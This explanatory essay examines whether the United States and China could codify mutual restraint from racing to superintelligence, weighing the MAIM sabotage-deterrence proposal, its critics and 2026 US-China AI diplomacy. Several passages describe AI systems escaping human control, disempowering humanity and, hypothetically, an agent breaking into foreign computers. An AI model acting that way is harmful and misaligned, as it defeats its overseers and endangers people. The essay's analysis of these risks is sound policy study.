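# Could rival states codify mutual forbearance from bids for superintelligence?

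## What would states be giving up, and what would it mean to codify that?

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but leading AI companies are openly working towards it. A state makes a bid for superintelligence when it tries, directly or through its companies, to build it first and gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Under mutual forbearance, each side refrains from such a bid because it expects the other to do the same.

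The question arises mainly between the United States and China, which set up official talks on AI in September 2026. Some strategists think the two could hold back without trusting each other at all. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would answer any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and the prospect of sabotage would deter everyone from trying. This restraint would exist only in the calculations of officials on each side. Codifying it would mean writing it into a political statement or a binding treaty that both governments agreed to.

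A state that forbears from a bid for superintelligence gives up trying to get so far ahead in AI that nobody can catch up. It could still train better models, sell them abroad and put them in its armed forces. A state that lacks the chips for a bid is not forbearing, because it is unable to make one, but outsiders may not be able to tell inability from restraint.

### The prize and the two fears

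A state that forbears would give up a chance at an enormous benefit. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In a mathematical model of the race from RAND, the American research institute that published their paper, a state speeds up or holds back depending on how the perceived benefit of being first compares with the perceived risks. In these terms, a forbearing state exchanges its chance at the benefit for a lower risk and a rival that has given up the same chance.

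In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr describes two fears a government could have if it thought a rival was on the verge of superintelligence. One is that whoever controls the system would subjugate its country economically, technologically and militarily. The other is that nobody would control the system. He notes that great powers facing threats on this scale have sometimes started preventive wars.

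In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, regard the second fear, loss of control, as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They expect that AI would pursue goals at odds with humanity's interests and disempower people, probably to the point of extinction. A government that fears loss of control, even if it thinks the risk is lower than they do, has a reason to stop both its rival's bid and its own. It is therefore much easier to persuade to forbear than a government that fears only domination, which has a reason to stop its rival and carry on itself.

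Mazarr doubts that the advantage would be so large. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with slower gains in fields such as biology, where causes are too tangled for more intelligence to bring proportionate results. No one would then gain hegemony all at once. If he is right, states give up less by forbearing, and forbearance is also less urgent. But he grants that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and a leader who expects a sudden and total advantage will act on that expectation whether or not it is correct.

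### From silence to a treaty

States can commit themselves to restraint more or less tightly. Take as the line fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors (the MAIM authors call this "intelligence recursion"). Here is an imagined sentence for each form of restraint, from the loosest to the tightest:

1. Unspoken restraint, or a tacit norm. An adviser tells the president in private: "If we let the models do the research by themselves, Beijing will think we're going for it. So we don't."
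2. A unilateral declaration. "The United States will not conduct fully autonomous AI research."
3. Parallel declarations. A week later Beijing publishes its own document: "China will not be the first to conduct AI research without human direction."
4. A joint political statement. "The two sides affirm that people must direct the development of new AI systems."
5. A verified treaty. "Each Party shall keep people in charge of all AI research at its listed data centres, and shall admit the other Party's inspectors within three days of a request."

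The wording differs from one example to the next, as it would in practice. In the parallel declarations, the two governments make different promises. Washington's is unconditional, while Beijing's lapses once someone else goes first, and "without human direction" may cover more or less than "fully autonomous". A joint statement gives them a single text, but each can interpret the word "direct" as it likes. Only the treaty specifies where the rule applies and provides for verification, which, unlike spying, uses agreed methods for each side to confirm that the other complies.

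Strictly speaking, codification begins with the joint statement, which is not legally binding but uses wording the states have agreed on. The declarations before it are declared norms, which are public standards that a government can drop if it changes its mind.

What states would give up also depends on which restraint they codify. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, a declared norm against sabotage that could let the race continue. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but offers them as a basis for further confidence-building. Barnett and Scher go much further and call for an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI development, with the means to monitor and enforce it built in advance. They treat a world of mutual sabotage threats as a separate scenario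 and ask, among other research questions, what might turn it into a verified agreement.

A state may prefer to leave its forbearance largely unspoken because it wants its rival to keep fearing the worst, or because it worries that offering to negotiate will make it look eager. Schelling (1980), the main authority on what rivals can settle without negotiating, noticed both motives among Cold War adversaries.

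### Agreement without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling set people puzzles that they could solve only by guessing what someone else would guess. In one, two commanders each want as much of a map as they can hold without a clash, and each must draw a line without consulting the other. Fourteen of the 22 people on one side drew it along the river, as did fourteen on the other side. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines. The river was conspicuous and the map had only one, whereas it had several roads. Nothing about the river made it a fair boundary. Schelling called such a solution a focal point and applied the idea to war. The powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War held back from using poison gas, and he thought "no gas" was almost the only limit they could have found without communicating, because "some gas" leaves open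 how much, where and under what circumstances. A tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree.

Schelling saw many gradations between silence and full negotiation, and he thought conspicuous lines attract even negotiators who can talk freely. He also thought a unilateral statement could coordinate two parties. Suppose one of two parachutists remarks before the jump that he would head for the highest hill if he had to meet somebody on the ground. If the two later have to find each other, both will go to the hill, even if the other thought the idea stupid, because it is the only proposal either has heard. An American declaration on autonomous research might influence China in the same way, even without China's agreement.

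This is only suggestive, because the samples were small and informal. Schelling wrote that the analysis shows where to look for the terms of an agreement but gives no new sense of how likely one is. A deeper problem with applying it to AI is that everyone in his games does better with some agreement than with none, while a state that expects to win the race may not.

### How a line becomes a norm

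Two rivals may observe a limit without feeling that they ought to. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) studied how that sense of obligation develops. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and they describe three stages in its development. During emergence, committed advocates persuade a first group of states. Once a critical mass has adopted the norm, rarely less than a third of all states, a cascade begins, in which others adopt it quickly because they want to belong and to look legitimate. Women's suffrage, for example, was adopted by twenty states between 1848 and 1930, and by some forty-eight more in the next twenty years. In the final stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm.

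Codification usually falls late in the first stage. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that in most cases a norm must enter specific international rules or organisations before it can tip, because a text defines what counts as a violation and gives states a procedure for responding together. But codification can also come later, as it did with women's suffrage, which began to cascade before any international body had written it into its rules. A norm against bids for superintelligence could therefore exist without a text. They suggest looking for evidence of a norm in the excuses states make for not following it. In the 1990s the United States kept explaining why it needed land mines in Korea, which it would have had little reason to do if it had recognised no norm against them.

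The cascade itself fits AI badly, because it depends on many states adopting a norm, and only a few could make a bid for superintelligence. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for "critical states", without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose, but they think a cascade needs only some of these. The ban on land mines spread although the United States refused to join. Petrova, who studied the land-mine and cluster-munition treaties, argues that a norm can even take off because great powers oppose it. It is hard to see how forbearance could, since an agreement would achieve little if the United States or China stayed out, even with every other government signed up.

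### Denial and punishment

A threat can sustain restraint in two ways. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as a strong army on the border discourages an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in response, such as sanctions or nuclear retaliation, even if the act succeeds. In AI, a state practises denial if it can wreck a rival's training run, the long computation that produces a model, before the run finishes. It practises punishment if it threatens to cut off the rival's trade afterwards. An air strike on a data centre would do some of both, since it would stop the project and destroy expensive chips. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs*, a journal article on denial, acknowledges that the two categories overlap.

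Strategists have mostly trusted denial more than punishment, because an adversary can see forces that are already in place, while a state that has promised to punish may lose its nerve. Superintelligence adds another reason to prefer denial, since a state with a decisive advantage might be too powerful for anyone to punish.

The threat of sabotage works only if it comes with an assurance that states that comply will be spared, because a government that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back. A text on forbearance would therefore need to cover what rivals may not do to a state that complies, as well as what that state may not build.

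### Three obstacles

The threshold, or red line, at which permitted development becomes a breach is ambiguous, and Mazarr sees no obvious point at which a state would know to act. The rule "no gas" worked because armies could do without gas entirely. Neither the United States nor China plans to do without AI, so any line has to fall within an activity that both intend to continue.

The benefits are also concentrated. If the first state to build superintelligence keeps most of the benefits, as the racers in Frelinger and Mueller's account expect, whichever side believes it is ahead has a reason to refuse an agreement, and both sides have a reason to cheat on one.

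Breaches are also hard to detect. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Barnett and Scher are more hopeful about the present, since frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips and rivals can probably observe much of it, but they warn that this could change. Poor visibility also makes the other two problems worse. Inspectors who can't see much need a very clear limit to check against, and a small, undetected breach may be enough to win a prize this large.

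## How is the threat of sabotage supposed to produce restraint?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that it gives even rivals that distrust each other and cannot easily see a breach a reason to hold back. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper came out in March 2025.

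### Why a bid should fail

Suppose the United States makes a bid for superintelligence and China finds out. If the Americans keep control of the system they build, it could give them weapons that nobody else can match. Some of these would leave nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure all at once, while others would end it, for instance by revealing the position of every missile submarine and mobile launcher. If the Americans lose control of the system, China is in as much danger as they are. China therefore has a reason to stop the bid whether or not it thinks American engineers can control the system.

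The bid might also fail. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case in which an American crash programme keeps control of its AI but never reaches superintelligence, and the balance of power barely changes. They expect Beijing to condemn the programme as a severe escalation anyway. A rival has to decide how to respond while the project is running, when it can only guess at the result.

A rival state may not have long to decide whether to sabotage a project. "Superintelligence Strategy" illustrates an intelligence recursion with one AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human. In theory, 10,000 copies of it would equal a million researchers working around the clock. Even if they sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A country six months behind when the recursion began would then trail by five years' worth of progress at the old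 pace.

The rival also has the means to carry out sabotage. Frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Data centres can be built underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, some of it diverted from chips. Later expanding the site to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult. Building underground also doesn't protect against hackers or disloyal employees, and a rival would have years to sabotage the site before it opened. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the argument, adds that security at most AI companies is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

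Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state making a bid should therefore expect to lose the project if any one rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk. Every state capable of sabotage thus holds a veto, and the one most worried about the risk sets the limit for everyone.

### From espionage to open hostilities

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the ways of stopping a project as a ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, since a state has to know what its rival is doing before it can interfere. Next comes covert sabotage, which the victim may not recognise as an attack, followed by overt cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. At the top are broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they deny advocating attacks of any kind. They compare themselves to the analysts who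 described mutual assured destruction during the Cold War without wanting a nuclear war.

A ladder of increasingly harsh threats has some advantages over a single large one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Refining MAIM* (2025), points out that it gives the target a chance to back down at each step. The attacker can also find out whether a mild measure works before trying a harsher one, and show its determination gradually. But at the top of the ladder, where the threat extends to unrelated assets, the aim shifts from denial to punishment, and the danger of escalation grows.

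### Why this is not nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, under which each nuclear power can absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker. That threat deters governments from using weapons they already have, whereas MAIM is supposed to deter them from building superintelligence. The rival would sabotage the project before it was complete, so the threat doesn't depend on being able to survive a first strike.

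Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A nuclear attack, they argue, crosses an unmistakable line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough weapons survive for a counterstrike, and the counterstrike gets through. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this in advance. They think AI lacks the clear line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding, and that the other three features are in doubt.

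Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which are pre-emptive. A state disrupts a project because it sees an imminent threat, so it needs no capacity to retaliate. Nobody has to know who did it either, because a project likely to fail is a bad investment whoever makes it fail. The reply revises the original argument as well as clarifying it, since Hendrycks and his original co-authors had written that a state seeking a monopoly could expect a "retaliatory response". Khoja has said that the later essay perhaps argues the case better than the original paper.

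The reply answers the objections about attribution and the surviving counterstrike, but not the others. The saboteur still has to know when to act, detect the project in time and succeed, and the bidder has to expect the saboteur to do all three.

The reply is only half right even about attribution, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use sabotage as a signal, with each step showing more discomfort and more willingness to escalate. The signal works only if the victim knows who attacked it and why. If engineers mistake a covert attack for a bug, it delays the project without warning anyone.

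### The default and its upkeep

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both a description and a recommendation, and readers have had trouble telling the two apart. Their abstract says that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but an appendix says that it may soon exist. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the claim was about how the world will work or how it should. A commenter who defended the paper beneath their article granted that this could have been clearer, and wrote that states can spy on each other's big AI projects and cripple them, and should keep it that way.

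The policy takes deliberate work, even though it is called a "default". Each side should make clear how it would respond at each stage of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider war. States should keep advanced chips away from extremists and rogue regimes, which might ignore threats that would restrain a great power. They should get better at cyberattacks so that they don't have to resort to missiles. They should also build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, to keep civilians away from a strike.

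Rivals also need to distinguish projects that are designing new models from data centres that only run consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency and inspections for this, in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory. Human inspectors might learn secrets, so an AI inspector could instead examine code on site and report only whether the facility complied. Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative but increasingly plausible. They also mention joint off-switches, which several states could use to halt a project together.

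The threat of sabotage requires AI projects to be vulnerable, but only to a degree. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that AI companies protect their systems against well-financed terrorists, but not to the standard that would keep out the most capable states. Companies would have to be secure enough to prevent theft by criminals but open enough for a rival government to watch them and, if necessary, break in. Barnett and Scher see the same requirement and ask whether real projects will meet it. Heads of security at AI companies seem unlikely to accept it as a goal.

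### No treaty, but some understandings

Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff can begin without lengthy treaty negotiations, because states need only recognise the situation they are in. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium, in which the great powers would all stop once AI reached some dangerous level, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret. Without verification and the threat of force, they argue, states would break their word.

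Yet they also ask for "formal understandings" that states will not fortify their data centres. Fortifying them might not work, but a rumour of it could persuade a rival that a bid for superintelligence had begun. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

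These positions are compatible if the objection is only to promises that nothing enforces, and Hendrycks and Khoja say more plainly that it is. In their view, the minimal version of MAIM needs no new treaties, while more stable versions include verification and enforcement. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations, and they think the instruments of deterrence could provide that. States would then codify restraint after establishing deterrence, and their agreement would depend on the threat of sabotage remaining credible after they signed it.

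An understanding not to fortify AI projects would still be a strange first text. It need not mention superintelligence, and it would oblige each government to leave its most valuable AI projects open to attack by the other, which is a lot to ask of a legislature. It would also be easy to evade. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could protect its projects by committing in advance to massive retaliation against any saboteur. The defender of the paper who replied to them calls this "effective hardening" and thinks it plausible, though destabilising. Inspectors can't look for a threat to retaliate as they can for a bunker, so a useful text would have to cover what governments declare as well as what they build.

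It isn't clear how states would get the inspections, either. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state that cannot see whether its rival has crossed the line cannot credibly threaten to act when it does. He suggests that the state could instead threaten assets unconnected with dangerous AI until the rival allowed inspections. He calls this a form of blackmail that states have reason to resist, and says that anyone who obtained transparency this way would have to scrutinise it very closely.

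### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose to renounce superintelligence. They write that the standoff should not last for decades, and their conclusion describes what would follow it. AI would make countries richer, leaders would see more to gain from trade, and tensions would ease. The powers would then develop superintelligence jointly, through a slow intelligence recursion supervised by several states, with a negotiated division of the benefits.

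Hendrycks and colleagues want states to accept very little risk from superintelligence. Before the first nuclear test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues would like governments to stay near that figure, and they warn that officials in a race might tolerate a risk above ten per cent.

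Forbearance in this scheme only postpones bids for superintelligence, so states would have two stages to codify. The rules for the standoff would list what states may not do, but ending it would require agreement on who supervises recursive AI development, how much risk is acceptable and who gets what. Each of these looks harder to negotiate than a ban. The proposal says little about how governments that have spent years preparing to sabotage each other's laboratories would come to run one together, apart from the hope that prosperity will help. The prospect of prosperity could also weaken restraint. Barnett and Scher warn that even if the United States and China credibly gave up seeking a decisive advantage over each other, both might still rush to superintelligence for the money.

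### Can sabotage stop a project, or only slow it?

A state will forbear because of MAIM only if it believes the threat. Drawing on Mazarr's work, Abecassis sets out seven conditions that successful deterrence has to meet:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted step without crossing the red line.
2. Others can monitor the line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the line clearly.
4. It is credibly able to carry out its threat.
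5. It is credibly willing to carry it out.
6. The threat outweighs what the other side might gain.
7. The other side is responsive enough to costs and benefits.

Abecassis considers the lack of a clear line that rivals can monitor to be the main flaw in MAIM. He also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a rival, and if it doesn't work, even a perfect line would not help. Developers monitor training runs closely, so they might notice interference long before a run ends, and they can restart from an earlier version. Hendrycks and colleagues' model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. According to Abecassis, it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware may be more varied and more widely scattered than the centrifuges were, and operators who notice an attack can limit the damage by switching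 machines off.

He also reports on tabletop exercises in which players act out an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides commonly sabotage each other in secret, and both continue at a slower pace. Even when players used unrestricted cyberwarfare or physical strikes, he had not seen AI development halt.

Neither piece of evidence is strong. Stuxnet was one operation, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to limit the damage, so the 11 per cent is a poor guide to what an open attack could do. Abecassis calls the exercises a limited sample, and their results depend on what the players and organisers believe about sabotage. Other work gives his view some support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving states with leading cyber capabilities. Wildeford and Delaney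 add that a determined government can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training somewhere else.

Sabotage may also get harder with time. Better algorithms and chips do not depend on any one building, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect them to eventually let developers pass today's frontier without giant data centres. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI but is unlikely to stop it for good. Barnett and Scher ask whether states might run out of methods, since each attack shows the victim another gap to close. Companies could also use large numbers of AIs to find and repair their own weaknesses. If the quieter methods stopped working, a government that suspected a bid would have to either launch missiles or do nothing.

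Fear of retaliation may deter a state from sabotaging a rival's AI project. Missiles are a poor threat to make against a nuclear power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They don't rule it out, because the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could clearly see a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. Cyberattacks might not be safe either. Wildeford and Delaney point out that under a 2018 American policy, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

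Delay matters so much because the prize is so large. If a government thinks superintelligence would be worth twenty times what the project costs, it comes out ahead on average as long as its chance of success is better than one in twenty. Sabotage would therefore have to ruin at least nineteen in every twenty attempts to deter it. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make the related point that a state that halts its own project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well try.

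Abecassis acknowledges that governments don't always reason this way. Risk-averse leaders might refuse to fund an expensive project that would probably fail, even if the average return looked good. But he thinks they could also become reckless if they saw superintelligence as their only route to safety. A government might also let private companies keep pursuing superintelligence because it feared that intervening would hurt its own chance of winning.

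Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. If a state races regardless, its rivals can aim their threats at the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, and push it towards safer ones. The racing state will also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it fortifies its projects and refuses to talk, it reveals its intentions, and other states can then consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state expecting all this would go ahead at any cost.

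This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but it gives up part of the original argument. Hendrycks and his co-authors had reasoned that states would hold back because their projects would fail. In the later version, sabotage may only make a determined state's project slower and more expensive, and stopping it depends on those next steps. If they mean punishment, restraint depends on whether a government would carry out threats against a nuclear-armed rival.

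Delay is also worth more to a state that is still racing than to one that has stopped. A country six months behind may need only a six-month delay to catch up if it keeps racing. A country that has stopped gains nothing lasting from the same delay and has to repeat the sabotage for as long as its rival keeps trying. If sabotage can only slow a project, the result could therefore look like Abecassis's exercises, in which both sides attacked each other and neither held back.

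Delay could support forbearance by giving governments time to negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence and cooperation could complement each other, with deterrence allowing more time to find solutions and cooperation improving the chances of finding them in that time. They add that too much hostility could undermine the cooperation, and they are undecided on whether states should pursue deterrence at all.

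## Are the United States and China holding back today?

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. If they are right, the United States and China are restraining themselves today, and diplomats could begin by writing down what the two governments already do. Otherwise, an agreement would have to create the restraint as well as describe it.

Even an unspoken norm would leave three kinds of evidence. First, governments would act differently than they would from self-interest alone. Washington might, for example, forbid a training run that an American company wanted and could afford, because Beijing would see it as a bid for superintelligence. Second, each government would expect the other to hold back and would have some idea of what the other considered a breach. Third, a government that breached the norm would make excuses, as the United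 States did for its land mines in Korea.

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that either the United States or China has limited frontier AI development because it feared the other. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, and reportedly to keep humans in charge of major military decisions, but none of these commitments limits what they may build. If a government did hold back only because it feared sabotage, it would be acting out of self-interest. That would show that deterrence works, not that a norm exists, though negotiators could still codify the restraint.

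### A race at home, restrictions abroad

Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Two leading American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that month that they were slowing down, but as a safety precaution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave China as a reason for going faster, warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Washington's controls on American companies apply to the release of finished models, not their development. Research has also sped up. On 5 November the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the work.

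The US government limits AI development in China, but restricting a rival is not forbearance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. If anything, this suggests that Washington does not expect China to hold back by choice. If it did, it would have less need to restrict China's access to chips.

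China has come closer to denying itself something, because it has been reluctant to buy advanced American chips. By May 2026 the United States had reportedly approved around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, a powerful but second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, with a limit of 75,000 each. None had arrived by then, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Chinese orders were still few. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains why in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists. According to Lee, China's top AI companies want the computing power because Chinese chips are no real substitute for some of their work, but officials concerned with security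 do not want to depend on American technology.

Beijing has therefore gone without computing power that its companies could have bought, partly because it feared American interference. US rules require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, and the Fudan scholars write that this heightened Chinese concerns about tampering and hidden backdoors. But China has responded by making more of its own chips. Domestic suppliers already supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. A project that runs on Chinese chips is harder for the United States to sabotage, so China's switch to them is closer to hardening than to forbearance.

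China may also be unable to make a bid. The Fudan scholars cite Stanford University figures showing that American private investment in AI is roughly 23 times China's, but that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on Arena, a widely used benchmark. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. It is therefore unclear whether China could attempt superintelligence, and its own government may not know.

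### Why the absence of attacks proves little

Neither government is publicly known to have sabotaged the other's AI projects. A supporter of MAIM could argue that the threat of sabotage may have deterred both from making a bid, but there are several other possible explanations.

The attacks may have stayed secret. Engineers may have mistaken them for faults, and a company that discovered one might not want its investors to know. A government can also break into a network and wait to do damage. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes strong evidence since 2023 that Chinese state hackers have entered American energy, water and communications networks. They have caused no outages, so counting blackouts would not have revealed the intrusions. These networks are not AI projects, but data centres depend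 on them.

A government may also prefer to copy a rival's AI rather than break it. In a memorandum issued before the Beijing summit, the White House accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (train new models on their answers). If the accusation is right, Chinese developers benefit from American laboratories that keep running, and Beijing would lose that benefit by shutting them down.

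Or perhaps neither government has decided that the other is making a bid, in which case the threat of sabotage has not yet been tested. Each may also fear retaliation. None of these explanations involves restraint in building AI, and from outside they look the same as successful deterrence.

There are some signs of preparation. The CSIS analysis suggests that the war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, has probably reinforced Beijing's view that data centres and other digital infrastructure are important targets. This is a judgement about Chinese thinking and does not report an actual plan. MAIM would have much better support if a document or a witness showed that a government had cancelled an AI project because it expected an attack. Any such document is probably secret, and historians may have to wait decades for it.

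### Promises about weapons

The clearest promise the two countries have made about AI concerns nuclear weapons. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them. The Fudan scholars write that many observers saw this as a sign that talks on AI could extend to broader strategic questions. The promise does not limit AI development, so a government could build superintelligence and still comply, as long as a person made the decision to launch.

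Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which he counted among the main achievements of Trump's trip. But according to AsiaOne's report of the interview, he described the agreement's scope in three different ways. He said first that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI would not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that humans would be involved before any "major military operation" begins. A drone that picked its own target would break the first version but might be allowed under the other two.

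China's account of the meeting includes no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the version that the Chinese government published in English, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He presents this as something the two countries should do, not something they have settled, and he does not mention the armed forces. The fuller Chinese-language report, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump", 2026), is no different on this point.

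A short summary leaves things out, so Bessent may still be right. But the presidents could have put the understanding in writing that same day, when they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint "Declaration toward Peace". Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists its commitments on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and the avoidance of nuclear war, but none on AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that more than a week later neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

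Even on Bessent's account, the understanding would govern how armed forces use AI and leave companies free to build it. He insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding, and in the same interview called for American laboratories to maintain their lead. The promise still has some value as a precedent, because a Democratic and a Republican president have both reportedly agreed with Xi that people should stay in charge of the gravest military decisions.

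### A dialogue and a hotline

The official talks on AI have been less steady. American and Chinese officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but the planned second round never made it onto the agenda after Trump returned to office in early 2025.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards Trump said they had talked about possibly working together on guardrails, and China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS published its analysis the following week. Bessent described the aim as a protocol of best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Rivals can discuss this easily because neither has to give anything up. The Fudan scholars wrote that Bessent had framed the protocol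 as a way to counter such groups rather than to constrain states.

The two governments also agreed in Beijing to call their relationship one of "strategic stability", but they meant different things by it. According to *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), the American account concentrated on trade deals, while China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave the phrase a wider meaning that included keeping competition within "proper limits". Such limits could in principle cover a race for superintelligence, but Wang was describing the relationship as a whole, and Liu connects his words more with Taiwan and with respect for China's political system. She thinks the new board for managing trade disputes leaves out AI and other hard subjects.

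The Washington summit in September 2026 produced the first matching American and Chinese texts on AI, but neither limits development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes them side by side. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same dialogue and channel but used "AI" in place of "SI". The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

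The channel's purpose is also unclear. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

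US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest description of the US-China AI dialogue in a New York speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

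If the two countries ever adopted mutual forbearance, a hotline could still make it safer. If an American company lost control of an AI agent and it broke into Chinese computers, Washington could explain the break-in before Beijing mistook it for an attack. But the hotline is for accidents, so a government would not have to report that it planned an enormous training run or was handing its AI research over to AI.

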